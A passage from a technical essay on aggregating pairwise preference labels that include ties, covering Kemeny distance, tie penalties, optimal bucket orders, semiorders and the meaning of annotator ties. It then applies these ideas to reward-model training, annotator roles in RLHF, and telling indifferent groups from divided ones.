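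Mirkin and Fenner (2019), in *Distance and Consensus for Preference Relations Corresponding to Ordered Partitions*, give a simpler way to get the same number. They list every true statement of the form "$i$ is at least as good as $j$" for each ranking, and prove that the Kemeny distance is the number of statements on one list but not the other. If A is ahead of B, only "A is at least as good as B" is true, but if they tie, "B is at least as good as A" is true as well. Moving from A ahead of B to a tie therefore adds one statement, and moving from the tie to B ahead of A removes one.

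The Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the smallest total distance to the judges' rankings, and several rankings may have that same total. With ties allowed, three responses can be ranked in 13 ways and ten in 102,247,563, so long lists need a more efficient search than checking every ranking.

### Why a one-sided tie costs half a reversal

Kemeny did not simply pick the values 0, 1 and 2. Kemeny (1959), in *Mathematics without Numbers*, set out conditions for a reasonable distance between rankings, and the book he wrote with J. Laurie Snell in 1962 contains the proof that only one distance meets them. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, list the conditions as follows:

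- Metric: the distance is never negative, is zero only between identical rankings, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third ranking.
- Betweenness: if a ranking lies between two others, the detour through it is exactly as long as the direct route.
- Neutrality: renaming the items changes no distance.
- Reducibility: removing items from the top or bottom makes no difference if both rankings have them there in the same order.
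- Normalisation: the smallest distance above zero is 1.

A ranking lies between two others if, for every pair of items, it either agrees with at least one of the other two rankings or ties the pair when those rankings order it in opposite ways.

With only two responses, the tie lies between A | B and B | A, so by betweenness the distance from A | B to B | A is the sum of their distances to the tie. Swapping the names of the two responses exchanges these two distances, so by neutrality they are equal. Normalisation sets each to 1, which is half the distance between A | B and B | A.

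For longer rankings, the proof also has to show that swapping two neighbours adds the same distance at the top of the list as at the bottom. Can and Storcken do this with three neighbouring items. One shortest route from $xyz$ to $zyx$ swaps the upper pair, then the lower, then the upper again. The other swaps lower, upper, lower. If an upper swap has length $s$ and a lower swap has length $u$, betweenness gives $2s+u = s+2u$, so $s = u$. Their proof never uses reducibility, and they conclude that it follows from the other four conditions.

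Betweenness is the most important of the conditions. To show that the others cannot replace it, Can and Storcken use a cruder distance, which is 0 between identical rankings and 1 between any two different ones. Under that distance, the consensus is the ranking that the most judges gave. Betweenness is reasonable for ballots, since a voter who gradually changes her mind from A to B passes through indifference. It is less obviously right for an annotator who marks two answers as equal because both contain the same factual error, since that label may not be a halfway point between preferring one answer and preferring the other.

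### A matrix that keeps the ties

In 2002 Edward Emond and David Mason found a way to compute the Kemeny consensus from a single table of numbers, the combined input matrix. For each judge, they score the ordered pair $(i,j)$ as 1 if the judge puts $i$ ahead of $j$ or ties them, and as −1 if the judge puts $i$ behind $j$. A tie therefore scores 1 in both directions. Adding up the judges' scores gives the matrix. If $a$ judges prefer A to B, $b$ prefer B to A and $t$ tie them, its two entries for the pair are

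$$c_{AB} = a+t-b, \qquad c_{BA} = b+t-a.$$

The statistician Maurice Kendall had earlier scored ties as 0. Escobedo and colleagues describe his version as treating a tie as a declaration of indifference, while Emond and Mason treat it as a positive statement that the items are level. The difference shows when we multiply two judges' scores for a pair in each direction and add the products. With Emond and Mason's scores, the total is 2 when both judges tie the pair, the same as when they agree on a strict order. It is 0 when one judge ties the pair and the other ranks it strictly, and −2 when they rank it in opposite orders. With Kendall's scores, two ties give 0, so agreeing on a tie adds nothing to the total. One of his correlation coefficients, $\tau_b$, is 0/0 when it compares the all-tied ranking with itself.

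Kendall's scores for a pair add up to $a-b$, which is 0 for both ten ties and a five-to-five split. In the combined input matrix, the pair's two entries are both 10 for the ten ties and both 0 for the split. Together, the two entries determine both the lead, $a-b$, and the number of ties, $t$. Averaging half labels loses the number of ties, as adding Kendall's scores does, because the average depends only on the lead as a share of the votes.

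Romano and colleagues show how to get from the matrix to the consensus. Their method starts with all items tied, and each pair that a ranking puts in the order $i$ before $j$ changes the total distance by $c_{ji}$. In the first example of aggregation, the three judges answered A | B, C and A, B | C and B | A | C. Tying all three responses gives a total distance of 7. Moving A ahead of C changes it by $c_{CA} = -3$, and moving B ahead of C changes it by $c_{CB} = -1$, which leaves 3. Separating A and B in either direction would add 1, because $c_{AB}$ and $c_{BA}$ are both 1, so the consensus is "A, B | C". The size of the matrix depends only on the number of items, not on the number of judges.

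### The rule for a single pair

For one pair taken alone, there are three possible answers, with these total distances:

- A ahead of B costs $2b+t$;
- B ahead of A costs $2a+t$;
- a tie costs $a+b$.

The tie is cheaper than "A ahead" when $a+b < 2b+t$, which simplifies to $t > a-b$. It is cheaper than "B ahead" when $t > b-a$. The only best answer is therefore a tie exactly when

$$t > |a-b|,$$

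that is, when the ties outnumber the lead of one side over the other. If the two numbers are equal, the tie and the leading order are equally good.

Since $a+b+t$ is the number of judges, the condition $t > a-b$ means that fewer than half of all judges prefer A. Kemeny's rule therefore puts A strictly ahead only if more than half of all judges prefer A, counting those who called a tie in the total. For example, if 40 judges prefer A, 10 prefer B, and 50 call a tie, the rule does not put A ahead, because a tie has a total distance of 50 and putting A ahead has a total distance of 70.

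If no judge records a tie, $t$ is 0 and cannot exceed the lead. An even split then makes all three answers equally good, and any other split gives a strict order, so a tie is never the only best answer. Romano and colleagues prove that this also holds for whole rankings. If a best ranking contains a group of tied items, the group can instead be put in some strict order or in the reverse of that order. Compared with leaving the group tied, one order adds to the total distance whatever the other subtracts, so at least one of them is no worse than the tie. Kemeny's rule therefore cannot recover ties from forced-choice data, where judges had no way to record them.

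Kemeny's rule is closely related to the Rao–Kupper model, in which a judge prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(m-\alpha)$. This probability exceeds one half exactly when the margin $m$ exceeds the perception threshold $\alpha$. With enough judges of this kind, Kemeny's rule puts A ahead of B when the true margin is larger than the threshold and ties them when it is smaller. With $\theta = 3$, as before, the threshold is $\log 3$, or about 1.10.

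### Changing the penalty for a tie

Ronald Fagin and co-authors treated the cost of a one-sided tie as something to choose. Their interest came from databases. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*, the conference paper from this work, points out that sorting records by a field with few distinct values produces rankings full of ties, which existing aggregation methods handled badly. In "Comparing partial rankings" (2006), they studied the distance

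$$K^{(p)} = (\text{reversed pairs}) + p\times(\text{pairs tied in only one ranking}),$$

whose full definition also appears in *Partial rankings* (2018). The penalty $p$ is relative to a reversal, which now costs 1, so Kemeny's distance corresponds to $p = \tfrac12$.

They showed, as *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) recounts, that $K^{(p)}$ is a metric for penalties $p$ from ½ to 1, a "near metric" for $p$ between 0 and ½, and not a distance for $p = 0$. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) gives the same ranges. An example with two responses shows why ½ is the boundary. The distance from A | B to B | A is 1, while the distance by way of the tie is $2p$. If $p$ is below ½, the path through the tie is shorter, which violates the triangle inequality. In a near metric, the direct distance can exceed the length of an indirect path only by a bounded factor,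 here $1/(2p)$. At $p = 0$, a tie is at distance zero from both strict orders, so different rankings count as identical and tying everything is always a perfect consensus.

A similar problem arises in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), which presents a method for choosing among voting rules by how consistent their results are across two separate groups of voters. Without a penalty for ties, a rule that always tied every candidate would look perfectly consistent. Kemeny's distance wouldn't solve this, since two all-tied results are at distance 0. The penalty has to apply to pairs that both results tie.

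The penalty also determines which answer wins. Suppose that $a$ is at least as large as $b$. Putting A ahead costs $b+pt$ and a tie costs $p(a+b)$, so the tie is the only best answer when

$$t > a-\frac{1-p}{p}\,b.$$

At $p = \tfrac12$ this is Kemeny's rule. At $p = 1$, where a one-sided tie is penalized as much as a reversal, it becomes $t > a$. The most common of the three answers then wins, because every judge who gave a different answer adds the same penalty. Romano and colleagues note that some methods published as "rank aggregation with ties" use this equal penalty, so they differ from Kemeny's rule.

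Fagin and co-authors proved that their distances for rankings with ties stay within constant multiples of one another. This is useful for algorithms because a ranking that is nearly optimal under one distance cannot be very bad under another. The best ranking can still depend on the distance, even for $p = \tfrac12$ and $p = 1$, which never differ by more than a factor of two. If four judges prefer A, three prefer B and three see no difference, Kemeny's rule ($p = \tfrac12$) ties the pair, while the equal penalty ($p = 1$) puts A first.

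### Optimal bucket orders and four groups of ten

The optimal bucket order is the rule that tied the two options in the earlier 51 to 49 split, where Kemeny's rule ranks the option with 51 votes first. Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2025) define it exactly in *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs*. The input is a table of numbers $c_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 that describe how strongly item $i$ is preferred to item $j$, with $c_{ij}+c_{ji} = 1$. Each candidate ranking has a similar table, where the entry for $i$ and $j$ is 1 if $i$ is ranked before $j$, 0.5 if they are tied and 0 if $j$ is ranked before $i$. The rule chooses the ranking whose table has the smallest total absolute difference from the input.

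If the input is the judges' average table, a tie counts as half a preference each way, and $c_{AB}$ is the half-label average. For one pair, the rule then just rounds this average to 0, 0.5 or 1, whichever is nearest. It ties any pair with an average between 0.25 and 0.75. In terms of votes, with A in the lead, the condition is $t > a-3b$, which is also the condition for $K^{(p)}$ with a penalty of ¼. On a single pair, the optimal bucket order thus makes the same decision as a penalty too low to give a true metric. (For longer rankings the two can differ, because they add up different costs.)

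The table below applies the rules to four groups of ten people. The first three columns give the votes for A, the votes for B and the ties. "Ties dropped" gives A's share of the remaining votes.

| For A | For B | Ties | Ties dropped | Half-label average | Kemeny | One-sided tie costs as much as a reversal | Optimal bucket order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | no data | 0.50 | tie | tie | tie |
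| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A first, B first or tie, equally good | A first or B first, equally good | tie |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.55 | tie | A first | tie |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | A first | A first | tie |

For a single pair, the optimal bucket order is the same for ten ties as for an even split of firm choices, because it depends only on the half-label average. A reward model trained on half labels could give the same decision if margins smaller than $\log 3$, or 1.10, were treated as ties. Under Kemeny's rule, a tie clearly wins for the group with ten ties, but all three answers score equally for the split group. Under the equal penalty, a tie loses for the split group because nobody in that group called one.

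The last two groups show why this extra information matters. In the last group, six people out of ten prefer A and only two prefer B, yet the optimal bucket order is a tie, which is hard to defend as a description of the group. A tie is easier to defend for the group with votes of 4, 3 and 3, where Kemeny's rule produces one because six people out of ten don't prefer A. But changing one vote can be enough to alter the result. If two of the three people who called a tie had chosen A instead, Kemeny's rule would rank A first.

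When labels are noisy, it matters how sharply a rule reacts to small changes in them. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a set of strict rankings an adversary would have to alter to change the consensus by a given amount. In one example with four items, where the consensus had to be strict, altering less than 5% was enough to reverse more than half of the pairs. The paper recommends merging similar items into tied groups, which made the consensus more robust in its experiments without making it less precise. In the 51 to 49 case, two voters who switch from A to B reverse a Kemeny ranking. The optimal bucket order also has sharp boundaries, at 25% and 75%, but crossing one changes an order into a tie, never into the opposite order. However, the rule can tie two items even when a clear majority prefers one.

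### Three responses that no ranking fits

So far we have treated each pair separately, but a ranking must fit all the pairs at once. Suppose every annotator compares three responses in pairs and gives the same labels: A equals B, B equals C, and A beats C. Even though the annotators agree, no ranking reproduces their labels, because a ranking that ties A with B and B with C also ties A with C.

The combined input matrix can still score each of the 13 rankings against these labels. Three of them come out best, each with a cost of 1 per annotator:

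- "A, B, C" gets both ties right and misses A's win over C;
- "A, B | C" separates B from C;
- "A | B, C" separates A from B.

The strict order A | B | C has a total penalty of 2, because it breaks both ties. Raising the penalty for a one-sided tie doesn't separate the three best rankings, since each has exactly one such error. The optimal bucket order problem has the same three solutions. Any of them a developer picks will contradict a label on which everyone agreed.

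Scores with a threshold avoid this difficulty. If A scores 1.2, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0, and a pair is tied when its scores differ by less than 1, then A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, as in the labels. R. Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom underlies Davidson's model, described such preferences in 1956 and called them semiorders. He illustrated them with a long row of cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but most people clearly prefer either the first cup or the last.

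A reward model already has the scores, so it needs only the threshold. Even plain Bradley–Terry training with half labels produces suitable scores in this example. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit puts B halfway between A and C, with a margin of 0.76 on each side and 1.51 between A and C. Any threshold between 0.76 and 1.51 reproduces all three labels. The example counts against trying to improve a reward model by making it follow a Kemeny consensus, because the consensus can express less than the scores.

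The pattern also arises naturally, for example when judges follow the Rao–Kupper model with $\theta = 3$ and the true margins between three items are 0.7, 0.7 and 1.4. Kemeny's rule, applied to each pair separately, then ties the two pairs with margin 0.7 and orders the pair with margin 1.4. These answers form a semiorder, but ties in a Kemeny ranking must be transitive, so the ranking has to change at least one of the answers.

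Mirkin and Fenner found a related weakness in the consensus when judges sort items into only two groups. Suppose three graders agree that the true order of four responses is A | B | C | D but may only pass or fail each one. The strictest passes A alone, the second passes A and B, and the most lenient passes A, B and C. The Kemeny consensus is "A, B | C, D", with a total distance of 6, against 8 for the full order, because ties outnumber preferences two to one for each pair of neighbours. Mirkin and Fenner show that the consensus for longer scales is also one of the two-group rankings near the middle.

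Half labels do better here. The average label for each pair of neighbours is 0.67 in favour of the better one, so a Bradley–Terry model recovers the full order. The graders' ties come from the coarse scale and are weak evidence that the responses are equally good. Kemeny's rule treats these ties like considered judgements of equality, and they outweigh the few real preferences. Many annotation schemes use coarse scales, so this objection matters in practice.

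### Missing judgements and ties

Judges often leave some items out of their rankings. Romano and colleagues distinguish three conventions for handling this, which differ in the pairs that enter the combined input matrix. Suppose a respondent ranks the three sources she trusts most out of seven. The seven sources form 21 pairs.

- The first convention treats the unranked sources as unseen and uses only the 3 pairs among the sources she ranked.
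- The second places the unranked sources together in a tied group at the bottom and uses all 21 pairs.
- The third uses the 3 pairs among the ranked sources and the 12 pairs that set a ranked source against an unranked one, but leaves out the 6 pairs among the unranked sources.

The first convention suits a viewer who ranks only the films she has seen. The third suits the respondent with the seven sources, who prefers her three choices to the other four but has given no opinion about the order of those four. The second adds six pairwise ties among those four that she never reported. Romano and colleagues prove that the second and third conventions lead to the same consensus if the consensus must be strict. If it may contain ties, the second convention favours tying items that few judges ranked, regardless of how those judges ranked them.

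Escobedo and colleagues give an example of how much the wrong choice can distort the consensus. Of 1,000 judges, 999 rank A | B | C, and one ties A and C ahead of B. With the complete rankings, the consensus is A | B | C. If each judge's last-placed item is deleted and treated as unseen, the 999 judges contribute only the preference for A over B. No judge compares B with C, and the only comparison of A with C is the dissenting judge's tie. The consensus becomes "A, C | B", which puts C ahead of B although 999 judges ranked it behind. The third convention would have kept the information that each deleted item was worse than the ranked ones and returned A | B | C.

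Treating unranked items as unseen can also give too much influence to a judge who ranks more items than the others. In a second example from Escobedo and colleagues, nine judges each compare two neighbouring items out of five, and all their preferences agree with the order from first to fifth. A tenth judge ties all five. The consensus is also a five-way tie, because only the tenth judge compared six of the ten pairs, and those six ties together outweigh the nine preferences. Escobedo and colleagues correct this by dividing each judge's distance by the number of pairs the judge ranked, which gives every judge the same total influence and restores the order from first to fifth.

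In preference data for reward models, most comparisons are missing. Suppose a prompt has four responses and one annotator compares A with B and prefers A. The other five pairs have no label. If a developer codes them as ties, the Kemeny consensus ties all four responses and the annotator's judgement has no effect on the result, because any ranking with A ahead of B has to break at least two of those ties.

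The same mistake does less harm with half labels. With one win and five invented ties, Bradley–Terry training still scores A 1.06 above B, but the invented ties pull all the scores closer together without justification. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by recording "equally good" and "can't compare" as separate answers. If an interface has a single button for both, no aggregation rule can separate them later.

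## Indifferent annotators, indifferent voters and divided groups

Under Kemeny's rule, a voter tie always means that the voter ranks two options equally, which Emond and Mason, quoted by Romano and colleagues, call a "positive statement of agreement". An annotator who presses a button marked "tie" may mean the same thing, but annotators also use that button for other judgements, some of which are not about equality.

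### What an annotator may mean by a tie

Suppose an annotator compares two explanations of why the sky is blue and presses "tie". She may have any of these reasons:

- The responses are equally good, for example because they give the same facts in different words.
- One is slightly better, but the difference is too small for her to notice.
- Both are so bad that she sees no point in ranking them.
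- She can't judge them, perhaps because both rely on physics she never learned.
- Each is good in its own way, and she thinks neither that one is better nor that they are exactly equal. Philosophers call such options incomparable.

A half label suits responses that are equal or nearly equal, because their true margin is close to zero. A margin of zero may also be right for two bad responses, but it leaves out something more useful, that both deserve a low score. A reward model can't learn this from the pair under Bradley–Terry training, because the loss depends only on the margin. If the annotator can't judge the pair, it is better to drop it, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips that their contractors couldn't compare. For incomparable responses, it is unclear whether any margin is correct.

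Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, warn against confusing ties with disagreement, since annotators who all call a tie agree with one another. They also argue that ties aren't noise, because some options are roughly equivalent and others can't be compared. They favour recording a tie as a third label, but this label doesn't distinguish rough equivalence from incomparability.

### Testing a tie with a small improvement

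Philosophers have a test for whether two options are exactly equal. Suppose response A derives the colour of the sky from an equation, response B uses a vivid analogy, and the annotator prefers neither. Someone then rewrites a clumsy sentence in A, and the annotator prefers the new version, A+, to A. If A and B were exactly equal, A+ would also be better than B. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, the first tie did not mean exact equality.

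Many philosophers take such cases as evidence that the options are incomparable. Ruth Chang argues instead that the options can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity, besides better, worse and equally good. On either view, this kind of tie differs from a tie in a Kemeny ranking, where anything ranked above one of two tied options is also ranked above the other.

A threshold like the one in the coffee example is a simpler explanation and should be ruled out first. If the annotator notices only differences larger than 1, and the scores are 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.2 for A+, she prefers A+ to A but ties B with both. A further improvement, A++, can test this explanation. If she also prefers A++ to A+, then A++ scores more than 2 above A. B scores at most 1 above A, because she tied them, so A++ scores more than 1 above B and she should prefer it. If she ties A++ with B instead, no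 threshold on a single scale can explain her answers.

A reward model with a fixed threshold for ties can reproduce her labels after one improvement, but not after a second if B still ties with A++. Real annotators also answer inconsistently, so testing this would require several labels for each pair.

An annotator who doesn't understand the physics may also keep her tie after both improvements. More time or an expert's explanation could give her a preference, but neither would break a tie between responses that she understands and finds incomparable.

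| Reason for the tie | After one noticeable improvement to A | After two | With more time or expert help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal | prefers A | prefers A | still a tie |
| Difference too small to notice | may still be a tie | prefers A | may become a preference |
| Both too bad to rank | may still be a tie | may still be a tie | still a tie |
| Cannot judge | may still be a tie | may still be a tie | may become a preference |
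| Incomparable | may still be a tie | may still be a tie | still a tie |

A tie label in the preference data can mean that both responses are bad or that the two are incomparable. Asking the annotator to rate each response separately would distinguish the two cases.

### Three roles for an annotator

How a tie should count also depends on why the developer asked the annotator. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can supply evidence about something the designers don't know. Or they can have authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the wider public. Coyne works out what each role implies for choosing annotators, checking their work and combining their labels, and similar reasoning applies to ties.

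Under the extension model, the annotator tries to answer as the designers would. A tie means either that the designers would see no difference or that she can't tell which response they would choose. In both cases, the designers can look at the pair and overrule her. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Its designers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A split vote in such a project probably means that some annotators misjudged what the designers wanted or that the instructions were unclear, and it isn't evidence of a divided public.

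Under the evidence model, the meaning of a tie depends on what the evidence is about. If the question is factual, such as whether a medication dose is correct, a tie from someone who doesn't know the answer provides no evidence and shouldn't offset a pharmacist's judgement. Under Kemeny's rule, it can. If one pharmacist prefers A and two uninformed annotators call a tie, the rule ranks the responses as tied because the ties outnumber the pharmacist's lead. If the question is what a community finds offensive, Coyne recommends training on the share of annotators on each side instead of a single verdict. An annotator who reports what other people think may then use a tie to predict an even split, as Liu and colleagues assume, and that tie should be coded as a half label.

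An annotator is close to a voter only under the authority model. Coyne compares the annotators to a small legislature, whose members should be a random or representative sample of the population. The developers have to accept in advance that its decisions bind them. A tie is then a vote, and the developers may not drop it or overrule it because an expert disagrees. They also shouldn't measure quality by agreement between annotators, since representatives of a divided public ought to disagree. Even under this model, "I can't judge" is an abstention, not a vote for a tie.

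An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, relay a warning from Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig against applying voting theorems directly to RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of responses and changes as developers collect more data.

Many instructions don't specify the annotator's role. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that they could interpret these words according to company policy, community standards or their own understanding. Ties in a single dataset may therefore include forecasts, votes and admissions of ignorance. Coyne recommends a separate process for each quality, such as the extension model for tone, the evidence model for factual accuracy and the authority model for political controversy. A developer who did this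 could drop uninformed ties on factual questions and still count ties on political questions as votes.

### What forced choices reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that whether labels can show if a group is indifferent or divided depends on how the developer collects them. Their model takes one pair of responses, A and B, at a time. Each annotator $z$ has fixed probabilities of preferring A, preferring B and having no strict preference. The last answer, "neither", can stand for a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare.

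Write $n_z$ for her probability of answering "neither". Her lean, $d_z$, is her probability of preferring A minus her probability of preferring B. It is 1 if she always prefers A, −1 if she always prefers B, and 0 if she favours each equally often. Three numbers then describe the group (the paper writes them as $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$):

- the average direction $D$ is the average lean;
- the lasting split $S$ is the variance of the lean across annotators;
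- the neither share $N$ is the average of $n_z$.

Under a forced choice, the model assumes that an annotator with no preference tosses a fair coin. Her total probability of picking A is then $(1+d_z)/2$, whatever her value of $n_z$, and across the group

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1+D}{2}.$$

If the annotators are anonymous and each labels the pair once, the data reveal this probability and nothing else. More labels give a better estimate of $D$ but no information about which $S$ and $N$ lie behind it. The theorem states exactly which values remain possible:

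$$0 \le N \le 1-|D|, \qquad 0 \le S \le 1-N-D^2.$$

An annotator who often answers "neither" can lean less strongly toward either option, so $|d_z| \le 1-n_z$. Both upper limits follow from this inequality. Averaging it over the group gives the limit on $N$. Since $d_z^2$ is at most $|d_z|$, the average of $d_z^2$ is at most $1-N$, and subtracting $D^2$ gives the limit on $S$. The proof also shows that every combination within the limits can occur. $S$ is 0 when all annotators are alike and reaches its maximum when each annotator never changes their own answer. Mixtures of these two kinds of group produce every value in between.

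When A and B each get half of the forced choices, $D$ is 0, and three very different groups fit the data.

| Group | $S$ | $N$ | Two annotators disagree | One annotator contradicts herself | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise: everyone prefers A or B at random each time | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting split: half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
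| Universal indifference: nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The two columns on disagreement refer to forced choices. A developer would want to treat these groups differently, for instance by giving the two camps in the divided group different responses. But Saravanan and colleagues prove that for any two such groups, any test based on anonymous forced choices will be wrong at least half the time on one of them.

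### Repeated labels and a tie option

Suppose each annotator labels the same pair twice. Code a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, and multiply her two labels. The model assumes that her answers are independent once we know her lean, so the product averages $d_z^2$ for each annotator and $S+D^2$ across the group. Subtracting $D^2$ leaves $S$. The same result has a more intuitive form:

$$S = 2\times(\text{disagreement between two annotators} - \text{disagreement of one annotator with herself}).$$

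When annotators label the same pair more than once, those in a divided group disagree with one another, but each gives the same label every time. Annotators in the noisy and indifferent groups contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another. Repeated labels can therefore reveal a lasting split, but they can't distinguish noise from indifference.

A tie option measures $N$, the share of ties, and $D$, A's share minus B's share. With only one label from each annotator, though, it can't distinguish noise from a lasting split, because annotators don't call ties in either case. Repeated labels with a tie option determine $D$, $S$ and $N$. In an appendix to the paper, the same annotators label the pair twice with a tie option each time, which also shows whether some annotators are consistently more inclined to call ties.

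Suppose 40% of a large group always prefer A, 20% always prefer B, 30% never have a preference, and 10% prefer A or B at random each time.

- **Forced choices.** A gets the 40% who always prefer it and half of the 40% who have no firm preference, for a total of 60%. So $D$ is 0.2, but $S$ could be anything from 0 to 0.96 and $N$ anything from 0 to 0.8.
- **Repeated forced choices.** The 40% without a firm preference contradict themselves half the time, so 20% of annotators give two different answers. Two different annotators disagree with probability $2\times 0.6\times 0.4 = 0.48$. The gap is 0.28, which gives $S = 0.56$. $N$ could still be anything up to 0.4.
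- **A tie option.** The answers are 45% for A, 25% for B and 30% ties, so $D$ is 0.2 and $N$ is 0.3. $S$ could be anything up to 0.66.

With both kinds of data, we know that $S$ is 0.56, which is 0.10 below its limit. The difference measures how much individual annotators vary from one answer to the next, and here it comes entirely from the 10% who choose at random. Even so, $D$, $S$ and $N$ don't describe the group completely. Suppose that in another group, 30% have no preference, 46% prefer A about 96% of the time, and 24% prefer B about 96% of the time. This group has the same three values up to rounding, although nobody's preferences are purely random.

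With the usual label of one half for ties, the average label in the example is 0.6, the same as A's share of the forced choices, so the training loss still depends only on $D$. Kemeny's rule for a single pair also uses $N$, because it ties the responses when $N > |D|$. Here 0.3 is larger than 0.2, so the rule ties A and B, but it would put A first on the forced choices. The rule doesn't use $S$, so it gives the same result whether or not the people who chose A would choose it again tomorrow.

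### How far the theorem carries over to real annotators

Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data generated from their model. They simulated a rule for handling disagreement, which is to collect more feedback when $N$ is above 0.15, personalise responses when $N$ is lower but $S$ is above 0.15, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. The simulated groups had matching forced-choice results, and the rule did little better than chance with those results alone. Repeats identified the divided groups, a tie option identified the indifferent ones, and only the combination reliably identified all three kinds. The simulation confirms that the algebra works with limited samples, but it can't show that people behave as the model assumes.

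Repeated forced choices may sometimes fail to distinguish indifferent annotators from a divided group. An annotator who remembers her first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes a random choice look like part of a lasting split. Indifferent annotators can also look like two opposed camps if, out of habit, some always pick the longer response and others always pick the shorter one. As the paper acknowledges, a lasting split can also come from different readings of the instructions rather than different values.

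Indifferent annotators may also not choose as if by a fair coin. If they pick the longer response seven times in ten, forced choices measure $D + 0.4N$ instead of $D$. A 60% win rate for the longer response could then mean that annotators prefer it on average ($D = 0.2$, $N = 0$), or that half are indifferent and the rest are evenly divided ($D = 0$, $N = 0.5$). A developer who doesn't know the bias can't infer even the average direction of preference from forced choices. A tie option removes the problem for annotators who use it.

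Measuring a single pair also takes many labels. If $S$ and $N$ each lie at least 0.1 from the rule's cut-offs and the developer wants to be 95% sure of choosing the right action, the paper's guarantee requires about 61,000 forced choices, 15,000 annotators who label the pair twice, and 960 labels with a tie option. These are conservative upper bounds, and the simulations used far fewer labels, but many preference datasets have only a few labels per pair.

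Estimating the average of $S$ over many pairs would be cheaper than estimating it for each pair. The formula for $S$ in terms of disagreement holds for every pair, so it also holds for averages. A developer could have one annotator label each pair twice and another label it once, then separately average the disagreement within and between annotators over thousands of pairs. This would estimate the typical lasting split for a topic, but not for any particular pair.

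### Opposed groups and the best of three

A developer can also detect a divided group by showing people more than two responses at a time. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) argue for this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity: The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*. They use "ternary preference" to mean a choice of the best of three responses, whereas Guo and colleagues use it to mean a comparison of two responses that can end in a tie.

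In the model of Chidambaram and colleagues, each response has measurable features, such as relevance and style, and each person scores responses by weighting these features in her own way. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. If one half gives a pair the margin $m$, the other half gives it $-m$, and the share of people who choose A is

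$$\tfrac12\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\sigma(-m) = \tfrac12.$$

This holds for every possible pair, so collecting more pairs doesn't help if each person labels only one pair. A population that ignores all the features and chooses at random would produce the same data.

Now suppose people choose the best of three responses. Half of them score the responses 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Each half mostly picks its own favourite, so the responses get 44%, 12% and 44% of the choices. If everyone chose at random, each response would get 33%. The middle response's low share shows that the group is divided, even though all three pairwise comparisons are split 50–50.

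The general result, from econometrics, is that one choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given at least three options and an unlimited number of people. The result also requires that the responses vary enough in their features, that people's weights don't depend on which responses they see, and that extreme weights are rare enough.

The word "necessity" in the subtitle is too strong if a developer can collect many labels from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues themselves prove that enough varied two-way comparisons from one person reveal her weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model. The difficulty arises when comparisons are anonymous and isolated. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the related point that such comparisons can't reveal users' average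 reward. For example, if half the users favor A by a margin of 4 and the other half favor B by a margin of 1, the average margin for A is 1.5. But A wins only 63% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model learns a margin of 0.51.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their argument on simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. They took one choice from each person. Their method sorts people into types while it trains a separate language model for each type. With two-way choices, its accuracy for the two opposed types was 51.5% and 55.0%. With three-way choices, it was 58.4% for both, but accuracy for the third type fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposed types. The gain is in the direction the theory predicts, but part of it may arise because a choice among three responses gives more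 information than a choice between two.

Ballots in ranking theory usually cover three or more options, so they can contain information about opposed groups that isolated pairs lack, regardless of the aggregation rule. But choosing a favourite doesn't reveal indifference. If everyone is indifferent between three responses, or if everyone's preferences change at random, each response gets a third of the choices. The developer still has to let people record ties to distinguish these two cases.

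## Using a consensus rule to train a reward model

Kemeny's rule combines several people's rankings into one ranking, and reward-model training similarly combines many people's labels into one set of scores. A developer could therefore try replacing the usual training loss, which already acts as a voting rule, with Kemeny's rule.

### Pooled labels and the Borda count

The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) apply it to five people's rankings of three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red ranks above green on all five ballots and above blue on two, so it gets 7 points. Blue gets 6 and green gets 2, so red wins even though three of the five people put blue first.

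Bradley–Terry training on the pooled comparisons produces the same order. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit scores red 0.31 above blue and blue 1.24 above green. The model predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of the group prefer red to blue.

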